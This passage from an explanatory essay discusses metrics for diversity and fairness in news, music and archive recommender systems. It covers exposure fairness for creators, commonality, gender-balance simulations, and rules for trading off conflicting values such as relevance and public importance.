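| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Intra-list distance | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 | – |
| Accuracy (NDCG) | 0.41–0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

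NDCG measures how near the top a system ranks the articles people clicked, with a maximum score of 1. In the rows from calibration to alternative voices, a higher number means more divergence, which may be good or bad.

The clearest result is in the first row. The neural recommenders kept closer to the topics people had read before, as one would expect of systems trained on clicks, and this would suit a liberal recommender. Intra-list distance was close to its maximum for all four neural recommenders, so it could barely distinguish between them. This is because the researchers compared the words in the articles, and most pairs of news articles share few distinctive words.

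Other rows are harder to interpret. The 2022 version suggests that the neural recommenders would suit a public broadcaster with participatory aims, because their fragmentation and activation are low. But their fragmentation of about 0.9 is low only compared with the random recommender's 0.94. On a scale that ends at 1, it means that two readers' lists had very few news events in common. Even the "most popular" recommender scored 0.89, probably because it could choose only from the articles that MSN had already picked for each user. The extended version replaces the broadcaster example with one that the data support much better, a publisher that wants to match readers' interests.

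On party mentions, the random recommender diverged from the supply about twice as much as the neural recommenders did, which is puzzling because a random selection should resemble the supply on average. Short lists differ from the supply by chance, but the neural recommenders' lists were short too. Taken literally, the scores make random selection the best choice for a critical recommender. Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not accept that conclusion, and say that developers would need to adjust their algorithms or optimise for the metrics directly.

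### What the scores depend on

Seemingly minor measurement choices can change the scores a great deal. The average calibration score was around 0.6 when the researchers sorted articles into broad categories such as "sports", but around 0.8 with finer ones such as American football and baseball, which made the same recommendations look much less personal. Readers with longer histories got lower scores. Scores also fell when the researchers combined a user's recommendations over several days, since small topics missing from one list may appear in the next. Averages can also hide large differences. In a later run on a smaller part of MIND, the average was about 0.57 for the two neural recommenders tested, but scores for individual lists ranged from 0 to 0.99.

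Diversity scores depend just as much on the choice of supply. Sports articles made up about 32% of MIND's training data but only 12% of the articles that MSN showed users. The researchers defined the supply as the articles a recommender could choose from for a given user, so their scores can't show any slant in MSN's earlier selection. This supply rarely exceeded 20 articles. A recommender that ranks all of them only reorders them, so without rank weights its divergence from the supply is exactly zero on activation, representation and alternative voices.

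If a newsroom hardly ever writes about a party, its recommender could match the mix of published articles perfectly and still show readers almost nothing about that party. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the recommendations with a source outside the newsroom, such as competitors' articles or the distribution of parties in government. This would reveal the gap, but the recommender could not close it until somebody wrote more articles about the party.

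MIND is also a poor test of metrics designed for political news, because much of it is sport, lifestyle and entertainment. The researchers used it because no other large public dataset had detailed enough logs.

### Party mentions and missing Wikipedia pages

MIND contains no labels for viewpoints, emotional tone or minority voices, so the researchers had to use substitutes. For viewpoints, they counted mentions of politicians and parties. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-*, which describes a simpler version of the software, explains how this could go wrong. The program downloaded each article, looked for names, tried to match them to entries in the Wikidata database, and checked whether each person was a politician and for which party. It could fail to match a variant such as "President Obama" to "Barack Obama", and the party data could become outdated after an election.

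Even perfect matching would show only which parties an article mentions, so an article that attacks party C throughout counts as representation for party C. In the worked example, supporters of party A could have written every article in the list C, B, A, A.

The substitute for minority voices was even weaker. The program counted a person as a minority voice if it recognised the name as a person's but could not link it to a Wikipedia page, so it measured something closer to fame. A passer-by who comments on the weather would count as a minority voice, while a well-known campaigner for migrant workers would count as part of the majority. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the measure "largely oversimplified", and they had no correct labels to check any of their substitutes against. Scores on this metric were close to zero partly because most articles contained nobody who counted as a minority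 voice.

A better label would raise other problems. Software that guesses ethnicity or gender from names makes systematic mistakes, for example about transgender people, and many people would object to a newsroom keeping such guesses. An article can also mention people without reporting their views, as when it names the fruit picker only to quote her employer's complaints about her. The table of results is therefore reasonable evidence about topics, which MIND labels directly, but very weak evidence about viewpoints or minorities. This weakness comes from the labels rather than the formula, whose construct validity can't be better than theirs.

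Vrijenhoek prefers simple measures that a newsroom fully understands, even "stupid" ones, to ready-made large language models, because people can criticise and improve what they understand. This is a good reason to start with simple measures, but a weaker reason to keep one that people already know to be wrong. A newsroom could ask editors to label a few hundred articles, test a simple rule and a language model against those labels, and keep whichever makes fewer serious mistakes.

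### The price in clicks

The random recommender's accuracy was more than a quarter lower than that of the neural ones, but this says little about the cost of diversity, because none of the six systems was trying to produce it. A small invented example gives a better idea of the trade-off. Suppose the app predicts these chances of a click for the five best candidates:

| Article | Party mentioned | Chance of a click |
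|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30% |
| 2 | A | 25% |
| 3 | B | 20% |
| 4 | A | 18% |
| 5 | C | 12% |

The four articles most likely to be clicked form the list A, A, B, A, with 0.93 expected clicks and a divergence of 0.38 from the supply. Replacing article 4 with article 5 halves the divergence to 0.19 but lowers expected clicks by only about 6%, to 0.87, because the swap affects only the last position. Moving party C to the top would reduce the divergence more if the target were equal shares, but it would put the article least likely to be clicked where most people look.

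Finding such swaps automatically is difficult because many existing methods for diversifying lists rely on distances between pairs of items, which don't work here. Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore present their formula as a tool for evaluating recommenders, to use alongside accuracy, and leave optimisation to later work. They also warn that outsiders could learn to game the metrics. For instance, a publisher seeking more exposure could add a sentence about party C to every article.

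### Whether everyone gets to know the same culture

Most of these metrics score one person's list at a time. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) look at the whole population of users, and at films, music and books instead of news. They start from the principles of public service media, which are supposed to address everyone, offer varied content and support what political theorists call cultural citizenship, which includes the right of different groups to be present in a shared culture and portrayed with dignity. A service that shows films by African directors only to people who already watch them may please those viewers, but it does little to make African cinema part of that shared culture.

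Commonality measures how far a recommender familiarises all its users with categories of work chosen by human editors, such as films by women or music from outside the West. The editors should be accountable to a wider community of people who know the field, so that the categories don't merely reflect the editors' own taste or the labels available in the database.

The calculation begins with one user u and one category g. If the user looks at the first k items, their familiarity with the category is the share of all its works that appear among those k. Since nobody knows where a user will stop, the metric averages over the possible stopping points:

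familiarity(u, g) = Σ (1 − γ) · γᵏ⁻¹ · (share of category g among the first k items)

where the sum runs over every position k in the list, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the user's patience. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that a category contains four films, two of which appear in first and third place in a list of three. The familiarity is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.25 × 1/4 + 0.125 × 2/4 = 0.25.

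The commonality of the category is the product of all the users' familiarities:

commonality(g) = familiarity(1, g) × familiarity(2, g) × … × familiarity(m, g)

Multiplying familiarities makes the metric very sensitive to anyone left out. Three users with familiarities of 0.5 each give a product of 0.125. If the familiarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is the same but the product is only 0.045. If one user sees nothing from the category, the product is zero, however much the others see. The researchers use logarithms because the product of thousands of small numbers is too small for a computer to handle reliably. Commonality also depends on the size of the category, since ten films are a large share of twenty but a tiny share of five thousand. The researchers therefore combine categories by ranking the competing recommenders within each one and adding up the ranks.

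In tests on data about films, music and books, Ferraro and colleagues found that commonality captured something that existing measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. It was also robust when some labels or users were missing. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that strengthening cultural citizenship may require recommendations that are not personalised at all.

The metric's name is slightly misleading, because the formula measures shared familiarity with a category rather than with individual films. If one user sees five films by African directors and another sees five different ones, the score is as high as if they had watched the same five, even though they have no film in common to talk about. Fragmentation, applied to films instead of news events, would detect this difference, so a public broadcaster that wanted shared experiences would need both metrics.

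The metric also treats all users as if they had the same background. Someone who grew up in Lagos may already know the films that a viewer in Utrecht has never heard of, and may benefit more from an introduction to Dutch films. A liberal would object more broadly that users did not ask to be made familiar with anything. That objection is weaker for a publicly funded broadcaster with a duty to serve everyone than for a commercial service, and weaker still if editors fill two places in a list of ten and the rest are based on the viewer's own taste.

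## Fairness to the people whose work is recommended

People who make films, songs or posts have their own interest in where a system ranks their work, because few users look far down a list. A broadcaster that puts two films by African directors in everyone's top ten helps the directors as well as the viewers.

For musicians, that interest is largely financial. Streaming brings in 69% of recorded-music revenue, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025). *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) explains that services commonly pass on about 70% of subscription revenue, and describes two main ways of sharing it. The pro-rata method pays artists in proportion to their share of all streams. The user-centric method divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played. Both methods pay only for songs that listeners find and play.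 Suppose two subscribers each contribute €7, and one plays a pop star 90 times while the other plays a harpist 10 times. Pro-rata sharing gives the star €12.60 and the harpist €1.40, while user-centric sharing gives them €7 each.

Position in a ranking also affects who gets a job interview and whose opinions people hear. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) connects ranking with freedom of speech, because the freedom to publish is worth little to speakers if willing listeners never find them.

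Fairness to creators differs from fairness among users, which concerns whether a system serves all its users equally well. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021), for example, investigated whether popularity bias affects male and female listeners equally. A music service could please all its listeners equally with songs by the same three hundred stars, but this would be hard on every other musician.

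### Six job applicants

Singh and Joachims define an item's exposure as the share of users who look at the position it occupies. If the system varies the order from one user to the next, exposure is an average over positions:

exposure(i) = Σ P(item i is at rank j) · v(j)

where v(j) is the attention that rank j receives. A common assumption is v(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j).

In their best-known example, a website ranks six applicants for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable.

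| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is about 0.71 and the women's about 0.39. The women are on average 0.03 less relevant, but they get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which does not match their formula.)

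*Equal exposure for groups* requires the two averages to be the same. The website could do this by showing half the employers the list above and the other half a list with the three women first, which would give each group an average of 0.55. With nearly identical relevance scores, Singh and Joachims found that the best ranking that met this requirement lowered a standard measure of usefulness to employers from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a drop of less than half of one per cent. But the rule ignores relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same lists, and roughly every second applicant would be unsuitable.

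*Exposure in proportion to merit* requires each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. Here the men would get an average exposure of about 0.56 and the women 0.54, so the website would put the women first for about 47% of employers. Singh and Joachims also consider making clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance. In their model, clicks equal exposure times relevance, so for these applicants that rule gives nearly equal exposure.

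Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to individuals instead of groups. No single list can satisfy it, because two equally good people can't both be first. They therefore require *fairness averaged over time*, in which every person has the same ratio of attention to relevance over a series of rankings:

(total attention to A) / (total relevance of A) = (total attention to B) / (total relevance of B)

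Suppose a service recommends one singer at a time, and its relevance scores, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Bea. With an ordinary ranking, the service would recommend Ana every time. Under fairness over time, it would recommend Ana six times out of ten and Bea four.

Biega and colleagues tested the idea on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as relevance and assuming that the top listing got all the attention. Unfairness grew steadily under the ordinary ranking, but it returned almost to zero at regular intervals when the system reordered the listings freely. The first reorderings didn't lower the ranking's quality because many listings were tied at the top. But in Geneva, which had 1,728 listings, each cycle took about that many searches, so a host who needed bookings this month might wait a long time for a turn at the top.

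All these definitions rely on an estimate of attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that a visually striking item draws more attention than its rank predicts, so a musician with an eye-catching album cover may get more exposure than estimated.

### Whether merit can be separated from past exposure

The case for making exposure proportional to merit is that a ranking turns small differences in merit into large differences in income. Proportional exposure corrects this while still giving better work more attention, so users give up less than they would under strict equality. Biega and colleagues derive it from equity, the principle that what people receive should match what they contribute.

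The argument's weak premise is that merit can be measured independently of past exposure. Biega and colleagues assume that the system's relevance scores are proportional to true relevance, and use them as a proxy for what people deserve. On most services, these scores come largely from clicks and plays, and people can click on or play only items they have come across. The scores also reflect prejudice. Singh and Joachims point out in a footnote that the women's deficit of 0.03 could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women. In that case the women are as good as the men, and proportional exposure would build those employers' bias into the ranking.

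A new artist is the hardest test of the formula. Suppose one listener in five would save a singer's first song after hearing it, but nobody has heard it yet. A system that learns only from listening behaviour predicts almost no interest in the song and gives it almost no exposure. By the formula, this is fair, because exposure matches estimated merit. A musician interviewed for *What is fair?* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) described the result as "a circle that never ends".

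Biega and colleagues' method ranks newcomers between people who have had too much attention and people who have had too little, because a newcomer has received no attention and built up no claim to any. A limit on lost quality also stops the method from placing a highly relevant newcomer too low. This helps the singer only if the system has some other evidence that her song is good, such as an analysis of the audio. When the ranking may be biased and nobody can confidently correct it, they suggest equal attention regardless of relevance. But the big music services already had 80 to 90 million tracks in 2022, and equal attention for all of them would give listeners a great deal of music they didn't want.

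A more practical remedy is to give new work a trial. If the service plays the singer's song to 100 suitable listeners and 20 save it, the true save rate is probably between 12% and 28%. That is enough to show a prediction of 1% was wrong, though not to rank her precisely against other good singers.

Small differences in early luck tend to grow as popular creators get recommended more. To counter this, *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a balanced trial. The service divides users into equal groups and shows each group two creators, one after the other, so that every possible pair appears in both orders. The paper's model assumes that users agree about quality and follow a creator only if that creator is better than those they already follow. With three creators and six users, the best creator ends up with four followers, the next with three and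 the weakest with two. This meets the paper's definition of fairness, under which the third-best creator, for example, must be at least the third most followed.

In their simulations, this start gave every creator at least an 80% chance of a fair outcome. When items were recommended by popularity or at random, the unluckiest creator's chance was 57% or 58%. The benefit shrank on platforms where popularity was already very unequal. The assumption that users agree about quality suits instructional videos better than music, since a jazz fan and a metal fan could disagree about which of two songs is better.

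### What musicians consider fair

For *What is fair?*, Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women, who had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. All nine wanted platforms to recommend less popular artists and to promote music by women until listening was balanced. So they accepted some influence on what people listen to, but they generally opposed steering listeners towards particular styles of music.

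They disagreed about quotas for local music. Three supported them, while five thought local music important but doubted that quotas were the right way to promote it. One suggested reversing the usual policy, so that large markets would have quotas for music from small ones. They also disagreed about new artists. Some wanted every listener to hear a minimum number of them, while others thought newcomers should find an audience elsewhere.

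They also disagreed about whether an artist with more songs should get more recommendations. Three said yes, four said no and two were undecided. Designers must decide this whenever they add up exposure by artist or company. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) uses an equal chance of exposure for each provider as its default target, so a singer with one song should get the same chance as a singer with thirty albums. Biega and colleagues note that adding up relevance over all of a company's items would give bigger companies more exposure, and say that whether this is fair is a policy issue.

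Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, asked musicians in the Netherlands similar questions and found less agreement about gender. In seven of the 14 interviews, artists wanted platforms to promote women and non-binary artists. In five they thought gender should play no part in recommendations, and in two they were undecided. One woman objected that "women are not some kind of helpless children". Neither group of musicians was a representative sample, and the disagreement is a reason not to treat the views of the first nine as those of musicians in general. Musicians also have a stake in the answer, and listeners may have different views about what makes a playlist fair to artists.

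### Simulations of gender imbalance

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, tested a widely used recommendation method on listening records from the music site Last.fm. Women made up 25.4% of the artists it recommended, almost exactly their share of users' past listening. But the highest-ranked man appeared on average between first and second place, and the highest-ranked woman at about eighth.

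Part of that gap reflects how few women were in the data, since even random recommendations put the first woman in about fourth place. The rest could be because the method ranked women low in most lists, or because some listeners were recommended many women and others hardly any, and the averages don't show which.

The team then simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to everything in their top ten and the system learned from the result. In each round, the team moved every man down the list by a fixed number of places. Moving men down by seven places raised women's share by almost two percentage points and reduced ranking quality by 4.9% on average. Moving them down by 20 places raised women's share by more than six points and reduced quality by 15%. The actual loss to listeners may be smaller, because the team measured quality against logs of past listening, which always have gaps.

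Real users don't listen to everything a system recommends. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) simulated four kinds of listener, including some who stopped partway down the list and some who were 10% more likely to play music by men. Over five rounds, the way the system reordered its lists affected the gender balance much more than the listeners' behaviour did. However, a 10% bias is mild, and a stronger one might matter more.

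Moving the highest-ranked woman to first place improved women's overall exposure more than a sophisticated method that intervened only when women were statistically underrepresented against a target of half. One likely reason is that short lists provide little data for such a test. Even if men and women were equally likely to fill each place, men would take all of the top three places one time in eight, so an all-male top three is only weak evidence of underrepresentation.

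### Evidence from live services

Ferraro and colleagues cite a 2020 field study at Spotify, by Avriel Epps-Darling and others, in which a higher share of women artists in algorithmic recommendations led to a continuing rise in the share of women artists in users' own song choices. This supports the simulations' assumption that recommendations can change listening habits.

Most evaluations on live services have not prioritized fairness. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed studies of systems that retrain on users' reactions. It found that 54% measured only performance, 17% only fairness and 29% both. It also found that live tests and industry studies were the most likely to measure performance.

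Fairness to creators is also hard to test. As with political posts, a test that divides only the users misses how creators respond to a new ranking, for instance by releasing more songs or giving up. A two-sided test captures these responses by dividing the creators too and showing each group's work only to its own group of users.

*The Price of Isolation* (2026) uses data from a live platform to study the losses such tests cause. Users in a small test have fewer creators to choose from, so they engage less, and the average creator loses engagement in the same proportion. The average doesn't show how the loss is spread among creators, which depends on how the system divides users' attention between competing items. A 5% average loss could mean that every creator loses 5%, or that popular creators lose nothing while new ones lose most of their engagement.

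### Assigning people to groups

To equalise exposure between men and women, a service has to know each artist's gender. Ferraro and colleagues had this information for 64,745 of the about three million artists in the larger dataset used for *Break the Loop*. They left out bands and other groups, and their source recorded gender mostly for established artists. A rule that depends on such data would miss many of the new and little-known musicians who most need exposure.

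The 2024 simulation's data included 950 non-binary artists, too few for separate conclusions. Software that guesses gender would fill some gaps in the data but introduce errors, the same problem that weakens the alternative voices metric for news. One musician told Dinnissen and Bauer that in metal you sometimes can't hear whether a singer is a man or a woman, and asked platforms not to guess. Platforms could instead ask artists and let them decline, but they would then need a rule for artists who declined.

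Groups also overlap. A platform could balance exposure between men and women, and between local and foreign artists, while recommending almost no local women. Adding a group for every combination would leave some groups with only a handful of members, whose average exposure would depend heavily on chance.

### What equal exposure leaves unequal

"Equal exposure for women" can mean equal average exposure per artist or an equal share of the total. In the data for *Break the Loop*, 23% of the artists were women. Equal average exposure, as Singh and Joachims define it, would therefore give women 23% of the total. Giving women half the total, as some of the musicians wanted, would give the average woman about 3.3 times as much exposure as the average man. People who think the shortage of women results from discrimination have a reason to prefer an equal split, at least for a time. But a struggling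 male musician could reasonably object to losing exposure because of a record label's past decisions.

Equality between groups can also hide inequality within them. If one man gets nine plays and another gets one, and two women also get nine and one, the groups are equal. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) uses an index that splits inequality in exposure into a part between groups and a part within them, and in this example all of it would be within them. In the 2024 simulation, exposure went to a smaller fraction of the women than of the men. When *Break the Loop* recommended the same most popular artists to everyone, the first woman appeared higher on average than the first man, but only 336 artists got any exposure, compared with 15,194 under the ordinary method.

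Some critics think the main problem lies outside the ranking. One of the two women interviewed for *What is fair?* thought quotas would help but that education also had to change, and some Dutch musicians suggested encouraging more women to make music. Another Dutch musician thought lack of exposure was part of the reason so few do, because girls who rarely hear female musicians are less likely to think of becoming musicians. If so, a fairer ranking would gradually increase the number of women in the catalogue, but this would take far longer than any of these studies lasted.

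Equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal pay either. Listeners may skip one artist's songs more often than another's, and a signed artist's streaming money goes to the label first. The harpist with ten streams would earn five times as much under user-centric payment as under pro-rata payment, even with the same rank in everyone's recommendations.

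## What to do when norms conflict

When a music service moves a harpist above a pop star in its list, the pop star loses a place, and some listeners would have preferred the original order. Stray and colleagues give another example of conflict, between free expression and safety on social media, where letting users say anything they want may leave others feeling threatened. They add that values can take effect over different periods, since entertaining content may meet a need tonight while informative content does more good in the long run. A designer who can't fully follow two norms needs a rule for combining them in the ranking.

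### Four rules and three articles

Suppose the baker's news app scores every article from 0 to 1 for relevance to her and for public importance. Article A, about the cycling race, scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for importance. Article B, about the farm-worker bill, scores 0.5 and 0.8. Article C, about a cycle path the council wants to build, scores 0.65 and 0.5.

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with 0.6 on relevance | A (0.66), B (0.62), C (0.59) |
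| Weighted sum, with 0.5 on relevance | B (0.65), A (0.60), C (0.575) |
| Minimum importance of 0.4, then relevance | C, B (A drops out) |
| Strict priority for importance | B, C, A |
| Best available trade-offs | A, B and C, in no order |

A *weighted sum* multiplies relevance by a weight w and importance by 1 − w, then adds the results. The weight sets an exchange rate between the two values. At 0.6, a point of relevance is worth 1.5 points of importance, and at 0.5 the two are worth the same. A leads B by 0.4 on relevance and trails it by 0.5 on importance, so A ranks higher only if a point of relevance is worth more than 1.25 points of importance, which requires a weight above about 0.556. The articles' scores don't show whether the weight should be above or below that value, so someone has to justify the choice.

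That person also has to justify the scales. If a stricter editor takes over and halves every importance score, A wins by 0.525 to 0.45 even with the weight still at 0.5.

Weighting assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, at a constant rate. Utilitarians reason similarly when they add up benefits and harms to different people.

A *minimum threshold* makes one norm a condition that every article must meet. Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally about money is whether people have enough of it, and an editor could take the same view of important news. Thresholds also suit people who believe that nobody may violate certain rights to achieve a greater total benefit. The drawback is that differences in score matter only at the cutoff. With a threshold of 0.40, an article that scores 0.39 for importance is excluded, however relevant it is, while one that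 scores 0.40 gets as much credit for importance as one that scores 1.

*Strict priority* ranks by importance and uses relevance only to break ties. The philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. Importance scores with several decimal places almost never tie, so the app would in effect ignore relevance. Grading importance as high, medium or low would create more ties and give relevance more influence. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a strict ranking of values for social media feeds but decided against it, because Schwartz argues that trade-offs among all of a person's values represent that person better than the top few values do.

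Designers can also put off the choice by finding the *best available trade-offs*, known as the Pareto set. An article belongs to this set unless some other article is at least as good on both scores and better on one. An article scoring 0.4 and 0.7 would not belong, because B scores higher on both. This method assumes only that more of a value is better if nothing else gets worse. Almost everyone accepts that assumption, but the method leaves A, B and C unranked.

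Weighting cannot put every option in the Pareto set first. C is in the set, but either A or B scores higher at every weight, so a designer who tries different weights will never see this compromise at the top of the app.

### Values with no common scale

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a correct weight because some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. One argument for this view starts with an editor who has thought hard about A and B and can't call either the better lead story. If they were equally good, any improvement to A should make it better than B. But when a new photograph raises A's relevance from 0.90 to 0.91, she still can't say that A is better. So neither article was better, and they weren't equal. Joseph Raz called this pattern the mark of incommensurability.

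A weighted sum can't represent the editor's judgement. It always scores one article higher or the two exactly equal, and at the only weight where A and B tie, the extra 0.01 puts A ahead. If her judgement is sound, every weight misrepresents the two values.

The usual reply is that choices reveal exchange rates anyway, because the app has to put something first. If the editors regularly put articles like B above articles like A, they are treating a point of relevance as worth less than 1.25 points of importance, even if they believe the two have no common scale. The rate is just harder to criticise if they refuse to write it down.

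The app can't avoid choosing, as this reply says, but choices need not fit a fixed rate. Suppose an editor ranks C above B, and B above A. Ranking C above B implies a relevance weight above 0.667, and ranking B above A implies one below 0.556, so no fixed rate produces her order. Her order is still coherent, and the minimum threshold in the table produces it. Even when someone's choices do fit a rate, they may have been made almost at random, and they don't show that the rate is justified.

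Designers can still combine incommensurable norms in a formula, but incommensurability makes it harder to defend a weight of 0.6 as a discovery about what relevance is worth. They could defend the weight more honestly by showing editors pairs of articles that swap places when it moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and asking for reasons to prefer one order. Editors may find such reasons for election news but not for sports news, in which case the app could use different rules for each.

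### Measured trade-offs in music

The size of a conflict is an empirical matter. Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, compared several rules for choosing playlists at Spotify, where a fair playlist was one that mixed artists of different popularity. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, the data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists, and very few of the highly relevant playlists were also fair. The study estimated the effect of each rule from existing data instead of running a live test. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020), in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4*, give these figures, with "diversity" as the name for the same kind of fairness:

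| Rule | Loss of diversity | Loss of relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity only | 0 | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Weighted sum, with 0.7 on relevance | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Minimum relevance of 0.7 | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Adapted to each listener's taste for diversity | 15% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

The threshold left listeners more satisfied than the weighted sum did but preserved less diversity, so an unknown musician and a listener could reasonably disagree about which rule was better. *Fairness in Ranking* reports that satisfaction didn't drop significantly until the weight on fairness passed 20%, and cites the study as evidence against the assumption that fairness must reduce relevance. That reading is too generous, because ranking by fairness alone reduced satisfaction by 35%, according to the survey.

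Under the rule in the last row, satisfaction rose by 12% although relevance fell by 21%, so the relevance score missed something that listeners liked. Part of the apparent conflict between listeners and artists therefore came from an imperfect metric. However, this rule sends varied playlists mainly to people who already enjoy variety, so little-known artists gain exposure, but not to the listeners least likely to find them otherwise.

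Mehrotra and Carterette also suggest looking for moments when the conflict is mild. Someone who asks for relaxing music often has no particular song in mind, so the service can offer lesser-known artists with little downside.

A later user study supports this. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues tested two ways of promoting underrepresented music, and neither reduced listeners' satisfaction with the recommended lists. One made the lists less familiar, which gave listeners a sense of discovery that could increase their satisfaction.

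Tests on old listening logs make fairness look more expensive. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) applied three re-ranking methods, labelled GS, BC and CM, to recommendations from Last.fm data. The results for one of the four models were:

| Re-ranking | Accuracy (NDCG) | Jain's index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.261 | 0.082 | 0.671 |
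| GS | 0.252 | 0.095 | 0.705 |
| BC | 0.170 | 0.216 | 0.801 |
| CM | 0.115 | 0.215 | 0.810 |

Jain's index and entropy both rise as recommendations spread more evenly over the catalogue. GS reduced accuracy by about 3% for a small gain in evenness, while BC reduced it by 35% for a much larger gain. Listeners might not notice all of that loss, because the logs used to measure accuracy have gaps.

The table also shows that the Pareto set depends on the fairness metric. CM is less accurate than BC. It is also less fair by Jain's index, so a team could discard it, but it is slightly fairer by entropy, which keeps it in the set. A team that wants to avoid favouring one value over another still has to decide what it means by fairness.

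### An archive of medieval charters

A music company can at least compare its options by revenue, but Monasterium.net, a mostly non-commercial archive, has no such common measure. It hosts more than 685,000 charters, mostly medieval documents that record legal acts such as grants of land. *Value Identification in Multistakeholder Recommender Systems for Humanities and Historical Research* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) lists what various groups would want from a recommender there. Editors want visibility for the collections they have prepared, archives want fair representation even if their records are incomplete, and researchers want relevant, accurate results. *Challenges in Implementing a Recommender System for Historical Research in the Humanities* (2024) adds that favouring popular, well-documented charters might satisfy casual users but hide lesser-known ones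 that a specialist needs.

That list drew on a few experts closely involved in the field. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, then held focus groups with 25 people, including archivists, developers, researchers and publishers. The disagreements did not simply divide editors from researchers. One archivist had never seen the site as "a kind of competition between archives". One researcher wanted specific charters and nothing else, while another thought researchers needed to be "constantly" challenged. A participant from publishing said that if nobody had looked at a charter for 150 years, it might raise interesting questions for that very reason.

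For a historian looking for a new subject, the neglected charter may be the relevant one, and recommending it also makes the archive that holds it more visible. Some of the remaining conflict comes from poor data. If an archive never recorded who issued a charter or where, software may score the charter as irrelevant to a search it fits. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues propose adjusting relevance scores for the quality of these records, and separately measuring how recommendations are spread across archives, periods and types of document. One participant feared that the system would otherwise perpetuate the interests of nineteenth-century scholars.

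The archive could also apply different rules to different tasks. When someone looks for a particular charter, relevance could have strict priority, and when someone browses, a minimum share of the list could go to neglected collections. Participants who run such systems favoured an interface with several recommendation modes, which would make this fairly easy.

None of these metrics has been tested in practice yet, and the focus groups included few non-experts. One proposed metric combines the satisfaction of all the groups using weights, but the archive would still have to choose those weights, for example by deciding how much a small monastery's visibility counts relative to an hour of a historian's time.

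### Letting users set the weights

If no weight suits everyone, a platform could let each user choose their own. Language models make this practical because they can label posts for many values from written definitions alone. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that lets X users set these weights. They collected 145 values from six existing lists, removed those that a single post can't express, and merged those that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78.

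The extension gathers about 70 posts from the user's feed, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value the user has selected, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the extension ranks the posts by the weighted sum of their ratings. Re-ranking takes five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present. Its average error in rating strength was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for individual raters.

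Of 12 people who tried both a single list of values and the full library, 10 preferred the library. Kolluri and colleagues then randomly assigned 257 other people to either the library or one of the six lists. Those who had a shorter list containing "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options moved their weight to more specific values, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. This is plausible, and it means that the relative weights people report depend on which other values they are offered, so a designer who shortens the list changes the feed even if no one's preferences change.

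The library also leaves out diversity of content, so a user who wants to hear from several sides can't ask for that directly.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the 19 basic values in Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle with conflicting values, such as caring and achievement, on opposite sides. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post must express security four times as strongly as another expresses tradition for the two to rank equally.

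Two experiments tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by values from X's ordinary feed when the two appeared side by side without labels. Guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, 141 people picked out the feed ranked by one of their own most important values in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. People can therefore steer a feed by a single value fairly well, but many have trouble seeing the result when they combine several. Because the experiments took place in one session, they don't show whether people would keep using such a feed or be better off with it.

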